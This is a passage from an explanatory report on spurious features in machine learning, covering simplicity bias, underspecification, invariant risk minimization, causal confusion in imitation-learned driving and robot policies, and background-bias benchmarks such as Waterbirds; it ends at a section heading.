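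L2 does badly here because it makes the learner *rotation-invariant*. Rotating a data set replaces each input with a fixed mixture of all the inputs, much as turning the axes of a map gives every town new coordinates without moving it. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions before and after, so it cannot benefit from the original inputs being separate quantities, most of them useless. Ng showed that any such learner needs examples in proportion to the number of inputs for at least one very easy problem, in which the answer depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold. His list of rotation-invariant learners includes multilayer neural networks, provided that their random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, but not decision trees, which consider one input at a time.

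This is a worst-case result, and many modern networks do not meet its conditions. For instance, an image network whose units each take input from a small patch of neighbouring pixels is not rotation-invariant, because a rotation would mix every pixel with distant ones.

Researchers tested the idea on tables of data, where each column has its own meaning. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that uninformative columns hurt plain neural networks more than other models. When the tables were rotated at random, the ranking reversed and the networks did better than the trees, as Ng's explanation predicts. *TabPFN* (2022) describes a different kind of network, trained on many tables beforehand so that it can handle a new one immediately. Adding useless columns lowered its accuracy too, but barely changed that of a tree-based model. The paper suggests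 including more useless columns in the earlier training. Rotation invariance would then matter less, because the network would already have learned that many columns are worthless.

### When two inputs always go together

More training data eventually reveals that an input matched the right answer only by chance, but it does not reveal a spurious feature, because that feature keeps occurring with the right answer as long as the training conditions stay the same. A model with two inputs is enough to show this problem.

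Let *y* be how hard a car should brake, *x*₁ the closeness of a hazard and *x*₂ the brightness of nearby cars' brake lights. Suppose the right answer is *y* = *x*₁, and that *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ in every recording because other drivers brake for the same hazards. If the model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, every pair of weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly. The pair (1, 0) uses only the hazard, (0, 0.5) uses only the brake lights, and the infinitely many pairs between them use both.

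Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero converges to the pair that fits the data with the smallest sum of squares. Each correction changes a weight in proportion to its input, so *w*₂ grows twice as fast as *w*₁ until the model fits, at *w*₁ = 0.2 and *w*₂ = 0.4. For a hazard of 10, the brake lights measure 20, and the prediction is 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 2 + 8 = 10. The prediction is correct, but 80 per cent of it comes from the brake lights.

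The model fails when hazards and brake lights do not appear together. On an empty road there are no brake lights, so a hazard of 10 produces a braking force of only 2, which is a miss. If the cars in the next lane brake for their exit while the road ahead is clear, the inputs are 0 and 20 and the model brakes with a force of 8, which is a false alarm.

The 80 per cent reflects only the units of measurement. If the software recorded brightness on a scale where *x*₂ equalled *x*₁, the brake lights would account for half of the prediction, and if *x*₂ were ten times *x*₁, they would account for 99 per cent. L1 regularisation is effective against irrelevant inputs, but it makes the problem worse here. The pair (0, 0.5) has the smallest sum of absolute values, so L1 would discard the hazard and keep the brake lights.

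A billion more recordings with the same link would only repeat the equation *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1. A single recording of a hazard on an empty road adds a second equation. Its inputs are 10 and 0 and its correct answer is 10, so *w*₁ must be 1 and *w*₂ must be 0. In this noiseless example, one rare case contains all the information that the common cases lack. A wrong label on that case would also determine both weights. If the driver failed to notice the hazard and the recorded answer were 0, the only exact fit would be *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 0.5.

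Something close to this problem occurs in real data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined models that predict a person's eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so analysts group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more on data from non-British people, and the British results barely predicted which models would do well there (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement).

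### Which fit does training prefer?

A neural network's preference among equally good fits also depends on how complicated each feature is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the task of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works for nearly every picture but fails on polar bears, while shape gives a better rule that is harder to compute.

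To measure the preference, the researchers built data sets in which any one of several features was enough to determine the label. A single cut along a simple feature separates the two classes, while a complex feature needs several cuts because the classes lie in alternating bands. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of one kind of feature at a time across the test examples to break its link with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature.

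The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing each 0 with a car and each 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle completely, although one reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In another test, the networks relied only on the simple feature, which could predict 95 per cent of the labels, even though each complex feature could predict all of them. Their accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent.

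Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues objected that the earlier work had relied on partly artificial images because it had no general definition of a feature. They defined the term rigorously and established the bias for the same type of network. This confirms the effect in small networks but does not show how strong it is in much deeper ones.

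The claim that spurious features are the simple ones is less secure, and Shah and colleagues call it a hypothesis. It is plausible for background colour, but a simple rule can also be right. A red light is easier to recognise than an officer's gesture, and a car should usually obey the light. A preference for simplicity can also do harm when no feature is spurious. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can perform worse on one group of cases than on another merely because that group is more complex for the network, even when the data contains equal numbers of both. If so, collecting as many examples of a rare case as of a common one would not guarantee equal performance.

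D'Amour and colleagues emphasise the arbitrary choices made in training instead. They call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The braking model's training is underspecified. If the weights start at (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), they end at (0.6, 0.2). These weights fit the same recordings perfectly, but the brake lights contribute only 40 per cent of the prediction.

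Epidemic forecasts have the same problem. Early in an outbreak, the growth rate of cases depends on how fast the disease spreads minus how fast people recover, so a fast-spreading disease with quick recovery can produce the same early case counts as a slower-spreading one with longer infections. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard model to such counts, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value used in the fitting.

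They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the average was 25.9 per cent and the standard deviation only about 0.2 points. Yet two copies disagreed, on average, on about half of these pictures, compared with a quarter of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

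In the work on simplicity, by contrast, every network relied on the same feature. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that a large gap in simplicity decides which feature a network learns, while random details decide it when several features are about equally easy to learn. This matters for a safety technique in which developers train several copies of a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. D'Amour and colleagues describe the technique as effective, but if all the copies have learned the same simple spurious feature, they will give the same wrong answer. Shah and colleagues found that combining networks left them dependent on the simplest feature.

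In both accounts, a good model is among those that fit the training data best, but sometimes a good model fits worse than a bad one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the surgical ink doctors had marked suspicious spots with. A doctor may have used information that the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history, so a model that uses the ink is more accurate on such photographs. Choosing more carefully among the most accurate models would not help, because all of them use the ink. The developers would need to know that the ink will be absent when the model is used.

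### Learning from several environments

Such knowledge can come from data collected in several places or periods in which the spurious links differ. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training method, IRM, that looks for links that stay the same across those places or periods.

An invented example uses driving data from two cities. In both, following an officer's gesture, as the software reads it, is right in 75 per cent of cases. Following the car in front is right in 90 per cent of cases in one city and 80 per cent in the other. Ordinary training pools the data, and in the pooled data following the car in front is right 85 per cent of the time, so the model learns to follow the car when the two conflict. If following the car in front is right only 40 per cent of the time in a third city, the model will do worse than a coin toss there.

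IRM requires a single final classifier to be the best possible in every environment, given the features it uses. A classifier based on the car in front should be 90 per cent confident in one city and 80 per cent confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. A classifier based on the gesture should be 75 per cent confident in each, so it meets the requirement. The model that uses the gesture keeps its 75 per cent accuracy in the third city, but across the first two it is 10 percentage points less accurate than a model that uses the car in front.

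The requirement is too hard to impose exactly, so the usual method, IRMv1, adds a penalty that grows when a small change to the final classifier would improve the result in any one environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRMv1 can miss the intended features even in very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM, and can do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to chance variation in the sample.

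Another weakness is that a model that ignores all its inputs also satisfies the requirement. In one artificial classification task in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), ordinary training had an average loss of 0.24 on the training data and 1.16 on new environments, whereas a model that used only the right features would have 0.47 on both. With one way of applying the penalty, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on both, the same as a model that always gives each class a 50% probability. With another, it had 0.40 on the training data and 0.51 on new environments. The method can therefore help, but the outcome depends on technical details unrelated to which inputs are relevant.

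*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the number of training environments sets a more basic limit. Suppose two spurious features indicate "stop" with strengths 2 and 1 in one city, and 1 and 2 in another. Each strength varies between the cities, but their sum is 3 in both, so a model can use the sum as a signal that looks stable. In a third city where both strengths are −1, the sum is −2 and the model gets the answer backwards. If the training data had also included a city with strengths 1 and 1, where the sum is 2, no combination of the two features would have looked equally informative in all the training cities.

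In general, each environment adds an equation that the model must satisfy, and each spurious feature adds a weight that it can adjust to do so. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when the inputs are linear mixtures of the underlying features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than spurious features. If there are no more environments than spurious features, IRM relies on spurious features, and a model that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the right one. They expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious features than environments. A fleet that records in ten cities would have ten environments, but more than ten things vary between cities, including road markings, vegetation and taxi colour. Dividing the data more finely helps only if the links between spurious features and labels differ between the parts. A random division would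 create many nearly identical environments, which would add no new information.

Their result for non-linear models, which include neural networks, is more discouraging. They showed that a model can satisfy the IRM penalty almost perfectly and behave correctly on nearly all inputs like those from the training environments, yet rely on spurious features for all other inputs. Its accuracy is close to zero in an environment where the spurious links are reversed.

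The failures in these proofs occur even though the learner has unlimited data from each environment and knows which environment every example came from, so collecting more data from the same cities would not remove them. The proofs also assume that the features follow bell-shaped distributions, and the non-linear result shows only that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. The favourable results are also narrow. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main guarantee in the original IRM paper covers only linear models and sufficiently diverse environments. Researchers have nevertheless kept developing IRM, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends it to learning without labels.

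### Intervening, and asking a teacher

Deliberately changing one variable can reveal effects that are hidden in observational data. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, describe a farmer who wants to know how a sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a path. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, so days when the sprinkler happens to be running also differ in rainfall. If the farmer decides when to turn it on regardless of the season, the link between season and sprinkler use disappears and the sprinkler's own effect becomes visible. Kaddour and colleagues also show that two causal diagrams that differ in the direction of some arrows can imply exactly the same statistical relations, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish them. They add that causal assumptions are often impossible to test with the available data.

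A recording of human driving is passive in this sense. Developers could intervene by staging a scene, or by editing the brake lights out of an image while keeping the hazard. In the braking model, one such change would determine both weights. A real system would need more than that, because it has millions of inputs, and someone has to decide which ones to change and what the right action is after each change.

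Littlestone mentions an earlier proposal by Leslie Valiant in which a helpful teacher instead marks the relevant features of an example. This removes the problem of chance agreement because the learner no longer has ten million candidates. But the teacher must mark the right features for cases that may never have occurred before.

### What the theory leaves open for large pretrained models

Many current models first learn from a large general collection of images or text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then from examples of their particular task. The theorems on simplicity describe small networks that start from random weights, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' results describe a learner with a limited number of labelled environments. A large pretraining collection comes from many unlabelled environments, and many links between features that hold throughout a driving data set will fail somewhere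 in it. For example, pictures from the internet show yellow coats on beaches and stop signs on T-shirts. With ordinary training, a model might then separate features that it would not separate if trained on driving data alone, though none of these theorems shows how much variety that would take.

Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues show that pretraining need not remove the ambiguity. They fine-tuned 30 copies of an image model pretrained on a larger collection. These copies did better than the ones trained from scratch, averaging 86.2 per cent on ordinary photographs. On low-contrast versions they averaged 46.2 per cent, and the standard deviation between copies rose from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. The team also trained the language model BERT from five random starts and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. The 100 models all scored between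 0.87 and 0.90 on the test, but they differed widely in how closely their judgements followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation with the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. BERT's 340 million parameters are few by current standards, so these results do not measure how much ambiguity remains in today's models.

Pretraining could also change the calculation for the 20 scenes with the stop-sign pole. If a model has already learned that features such as patches of sky never determine what a driver should do, and only a thousand candidate features remain, the expected number of lucky matches drops from about ten to about 0.001. Twenty scenes would then be ample, provided that the thousand include the feature that matters, which is whether the pole is fixed or hand-held. They would still not be enough to distinguish that feature from one that accompanies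 it in all 20, such as the worker's yellow jacket.

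## Experiments on driving and robot policies given more inputs

A car's actions change what its sensors register next, so a spurious feature can stop predicting the right action as soon as a trained policy takes over from the human driver, even on the same roads and in the same weather. Researchers have tested this by training pairs of policies that differ only in whether they receive some extra input.

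### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with an imagined car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Engineers train two identical networks on the same recorded camera images, but black out the dashboard for one of them. Both learn to predict the driver's actions with few errors. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well, while the other fails because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

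An invented example shows why recordings do not expose the mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The light in each image reflects what the driver's foot was doing a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first image of the braking, when the light is still off, and in the first image afterwards, when it is still on. It is right in the other 598 of the 600 images, or 99.7 per cent, and would score about the same on new recordings of the same driver. When the policy drives, however, the car never brakes, because the light stays off until the policy brakes and the policy doesn't brake until the light comes on.

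De Haan and colleagues built an equivalent of the light into five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Expert programs that had learned the tasks by trial and error supplied the demonstrations. In one condition, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among its measurements or as a digit on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced that number, or the screen had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

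All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Policies without the extra input scored closer to the expert in the task as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

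A statistical analysis of the recordings did not identify the misleading input either. For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two true causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading input, the previous action, fell between them at 0.654. Standard causal discovery methods measure what each input adds once the preceding state and action are known. All three inputs added less than 0.03 bits because each can be predicted almost entirely from the past, so these methods would wrongly indicate that none of them influences the expert.

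De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then compared its total scores in the task with different subsets. In MountainCar and Hopper, letting the policy act in this way identified the true causes within tens of attempts. They also tested GAIL, a method in which the policy practises in the task until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. The extra input made no significant difference to GAIL in Hopper, but GAIL needed about 1,500 attempts there and did no better than chance on the Atari games. The harm from the extra input therefore depends on the policy learning from recordings alone.

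Comparing policies by their scores requires a score that measures the right thing. Engineers can learn one from people's choices between pairs of recordings, but those choices can leave the same ambiguity about which features matter. If the drives people prefer happen to be on emptier roads, the learned score may reward empty roads, no matter how many comparisons it is based on.

### Policies that copy recent motion

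Driving policies often receive earlier images or their own car's speed along with the current image, because a single image shows where the car in front is but not how fast it is moving. These inputs also reveal what the driver was just doing, but engineers can't simply discard them the way they can cover a dashboard light.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as an input. The policy given past positions predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). The policy without them scored 86 per cent higher on distance driven and needed 1.3 interventions on average against 2.9. It also had 3.4 collisions against 6.5, though this difference is less certain because the collision counts varied so much.

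The car's current speed alone can cause the problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator on recordings of a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so the policies learned to associate a speed of zero with not accelerating. Some cars stopped and never moved again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*.

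In a comparison of driving policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, the share of test drives that ended with the car standing still for no reason rose with the amount of data. Ten hours gave the best results in most scenarios. All the recordings came from one small simulated town, so the extra hours added a lot of repetition and little variety. The policies also reacted better to cars of common models and colours than to rarer ones.

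A policy cannot learn when to accelerate or brake without knowing the car's speed, so Codevilla and colleagues kept that input and also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. This encouraged the network to use visual clues such as traffic lights and free space. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

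Making a policy press the accelerator more readily is a poor remedy. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that such a policy gets stuck less often but drives faster and hits other cars more often. This is another case of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Codevilla and colleagues saw the same trade-off in two policies that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it.

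Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that such copying occurs when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the inputs reveal the previous action. They tested this on six simulated robots. The policies received joint positions but not speeds, so a second frame gave them useful information about speed but also let them work out the previous action.

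To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the two-frame policy was more predictable than the expert it imitated. In Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth of the error for the expert. Some policies for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never started to move. The average scores show that the second frame was useful all the same:

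| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with Wen and colleagues' remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The second frame raised the average score in five of the six tasks, although the gain in Hopper was well within the variation between training runs. Copying kept the policies from making full use of the extra information, but did not cancel out its benefit. The remedy adds a second network, trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its inputs. The policy is trained to prevent this by removing information about the previous action from the summary, except what the next action also contains. In Hopper, one version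 of the remedy scored 683 against the plain policy's 293, even though its error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times as high. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement so far for policies that work from images.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) used a simpler precaution. According to de Haan and colleagues, during training it randomly hid inputs that might reveal past actions, so that the policy could not depend on them. Hiding inputs helped in their MountainCar and Hopper tasks, though less than their own method did. When Wen and colleagues applied it to the earlier frame, the average score fell in five of the six tasks. They attribute this to the earlier frame mixing the misleading information with much that the policy needs, whereas in the original setting a single number carried the misleading information.

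*ChauffeurNet* also switched off the penalty for departing from the expert's behaviour in a random selection of training examples, keeping only the penalties for outcomes such as collisions. This produced better driving than reducing the weight on imitation. A policy that copies past motion may match the expert almost everywhere and still incur a large penalty for hitting something.

### Increasing the number of misleading inputs

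In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) tested whether the damage grows with the number of extra inputs. In their task, CartPole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart using four measurements: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. They added 3, 6, 9 or 12 rescaled copies of these measurements, leaving out the cart's position. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by random factors between −1 and 1 in the test. With a factor of −0.5, a pole leaning 4 degrees to the left appears in the copy as a pole leaning 2 degrees to the right.

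Ordinary imitation and a more elaborate method called energy-based distribution matching both lost more of their score when there were many copies. Bica and colleagues' method still scored well. It learns a summary of the inputs that does not let a classifier tell which environment the data came from, so the summary has to leave out whatever differs between environments. They published the results as curves for this one task, with five demonstrations from each training environment. Although they call the added variables noise, the copies carried accurate information about the pole during training, which makes them spurious features. The test therefore does not show how much harm the same number of irrelevant inputs would do.

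Their second test used hospital records, and the policy had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added 20 variables that agreed with the doctors' decision 10 per cent of the time in one training set and 20 per cent in the other. Because the decision is yes or no, a policy could predict it well in training by reversing these variables. In the test data, the variables agreed with the decision 80 per cent of the time, so the reversed rule was usually wrong. Ordinary imitation was still 78.3 per cent accurate, so it must have relied mostly on the real measurements. Adding the invariance penalty IRMv1 raised its accuracy only to 79.1 per cent, in line with the weaknesses that theorists had found, while Bica and colleagues' method reached 85.5 per cent.

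### Large robot models under changed conditions

More recent tests cover *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Developers often evaluate them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models, most of which scored above 85 per cent on LIBERO, and changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. These are the success rates, in per cent, for three of the models, with one of them in two versions:

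| Condition | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, one camera | OpenVLA-OFT, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 59.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 6.6 | 43.7 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 81.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 79.6 | 68.2 | 85.8 |
| Background | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 79.4 | 51.4 | 76.7 |
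| Object layout | 31.6 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 77.1 |

The last two columns show that adding a second camera, on the robot's wrist, improved the results under five of the seven changes. It helped most when Fei and colleagues moved the other camera, because the view from the wrist stayed the same. It made almost no difference when the background changed, and the version with two cameras did somewhat worse when the robot started in a different pose.

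Several models were also good at ignoring clutter. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely lowered the success rates of five, including π0. Moving the target object lowered success rates much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised where the target usually was.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found direct signs of this in OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a model reached for the place where it usually stood and closed the gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the model picked up the soup. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once the target had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. π0.5 tolerated moves of about 0.4 units, and on one group of tasks with moved objects it succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while the other two never succeeded.

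Some models also ignored the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with strings such as "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before. When Fei and colleagues left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks and significantly worse only on the group of long tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. This is probably because the test tasks in LIBERO are nearly identical to the training tasks. If a scene almost always comes with the same instruction, a model can learn which movements to make from the scene alone, and training does little to make it use the words.

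Rewording the instruction lowered success by about 25 percentage points on average across the ten models, and by 33 points for π0, so the words had some effect. Fei and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they write in their summary that models tend to ignore instructions completely. However, a model can react to unfamiliar wording without using the instruction to choose the right object.

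Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and consistently found lower success rates than independent effects would produce. For example, if one change leaves a model with 60 per cent of its normal success rate and another leaves it with 80 per cent, both together would leave it with 48 per cent if their effects were independent. The larger combined effect matters for rare cases because they may be unusual in several ways at once.

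Varied training data helped a great deal. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall success rate in such scenes from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. The rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the robot's starting pose was changed.

Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus for a model that also learns to predict how the scene will change, against 85.7 per cent for π0.5. The model reached 96.2 per cent with changed starting poses, where most earlier models had failed, but moved cameras and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new method with a baseline on 1,506 of the altered tasks, using two different underlying models. With each model, the new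 method did better under six of the seven kinds of change. With one model, it succeeded on 71 moved-camera tasks where the baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. With the other, the numbers were 31 and 28, so the new method had almost no advantage on those tasks.

The earlier weaknesses were therefore not permanent limits of such models. It is harder to judge from these scores whether the newer models follow instructions. *ΔWAM* reports 91.2 per cent success with reworded instructions, but a model that ignored the words would also pass that test if the scene alone made the task clear. Asking for a different object in the same scene is a stricter test.

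### When more input hurts, and what this means for roads

An extra input is useful when it gives the policy information it needs and cannot get elsewhere, such as the speed of a joint or a close view of the object. It is risky when it reveals the expert's past actions, or anything else that merely accompanies the right action, and the training data contain too few cases where one occurs without the other. Many inputs are both useful and risky, as the car's speed was in CARLA, so removing them would also take away information the policy needs.

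The experiments show that this error occurs, but not how often it occurs on real roads. The two towns in Codevilla and colleagues' study had 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road. In most of these studies the expert was a program, whose behaviour may be easier to copy than a person's. The robot tests cover changes that researchers thought of and knew how to simulate, and their success rates do not account for how often each change happens. Some of the changes also matter less for cars. For example, a robot's external camera may be in a different place in each laboratory, while a car's cameras are fixed to its body.

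Companies operate cars on public roads with large end-to-end models, so causal confusion does not make such driving impossible. Far more varied data, practice in simulation and training on the policy's own mistakes could reduce it. But smooth driving is weak evidence that a model uses the right inputs, because a policy that repeats its last action is right except at the few moments when the action has to change. A more informative test would change one input and keep the rest of the scene the same. For example, a developer could take a recording of a car rolling towards a light that has just turned green, set the speed input to zero, and check whether the model still chooses to accelerate.

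## Experiments with irrelevant backgrounds and irrelevant sentences

Many experiments with irrelevant inputs use pictures and text, because it is much easier to change one input and keep the rest the same in a photograph or a school arithmetic problem than in a drive through traffic. Researchers change something that should not affect the answer, such as the scenery behind an animal, and measure how much accuracy a model loses. A model that used only the right features would lose no accuracy.

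### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested whether models that had learned to find and identify animals at a few locations could do the same at new ones. The images came from twenty camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild and which are triggered by heat or movement. The models did poorly at the new locations, especially at identifying the animals. A fixed camera photographs the same bushes every day, so a model can learn to associate a species with a place.

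The problem also affected practical work. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapsed when models trained in one region processed images from another. They attribute this both to new backgrounds and to species the models had never seen. Only the errors caused by new backgrounds are failures to ignore irrelevant input, but moving to a new region changes both the backgrounds and the species. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images, together with others from the Serengeti, to test models across regions.

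*Noise or Signal* (2020) isolated the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and pasting them onto other scenes. Pasting can leave odd edges that lower a model's accuracy whatever the scene, so the paper compared two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and one with random backgrounds that gave no information about the object. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is the *background gap*. If a model scored 95 per cent on the original photographs, 88 per cent with same-class backgrounds and 78 per cent with random ones (invented figures), the background gap would be 10 points. The other 7 points of the loss would come from the pasting or from using another picture's background.

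The paper found that mismatched backgrounds caused models to misclassify objects, and that models could classify objects accurately from the background alone. The background is a spurious feature because it carries information about the object in ordinary photographs.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

A spurious feature does the most damage in the few cases where it points to the wrong answer, and average accuracy can hide this. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to measure the effect. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes, and a model had to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most birds appeared against the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

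Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate. After ordinary training, a standard image network had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of only 60.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

These two figures are compatible because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 per cent of the training images, and the average weights each group by its share of those images. If the network gets 40 per cent of them wrong, those mistakes account for less than half a point of the 2.7 points of average error. In a separate experiment, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training gives 98.1 per cent accuracy when the groups are weighted by their training proportions, 88.1 per cent when all four count equally, and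 70.7 per cent for the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues' network classified all 56 exceptions correctly during training, so it must have memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked for new ones. They also repeated ordinary training under two conditions that made memorising harder:

| Ordinary training | Average accuracy, new images | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images |
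|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Much stronger L2 penalty | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Training stopped early | 93.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

A model that relied entirely on the background would score zero on waterbirds on land. The network whose training was stopped early scored close to zero on its worst group, although its average accuracy was 93.8 per cent. This fits the preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues found, since water is probably easier to recognise than the shape of a bird.

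Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong, and even a few errors matter when the smallest group has 56 examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses a version with corrected labels. The paper found that changing the mix of species within the smallest group lowered one retraining method's worst-group accuracy by about 35 per cent, so a good score may not hold even for other waterbirds on land.

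Sagawa and colleagues also found a gap between average and worst-group accuracy in data without pasted pictures. When a network judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy was 94.8 per cent on average but 41.1 per cent for the worst group, because few of the blond people in the photographs were men. When a language model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, its accuracy was 82.5 per cent on average and 65.7 per cent for the worst group, because words such as "never" usually accompanied a contradiction in the training data.

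### Image models of 2025 and 2026

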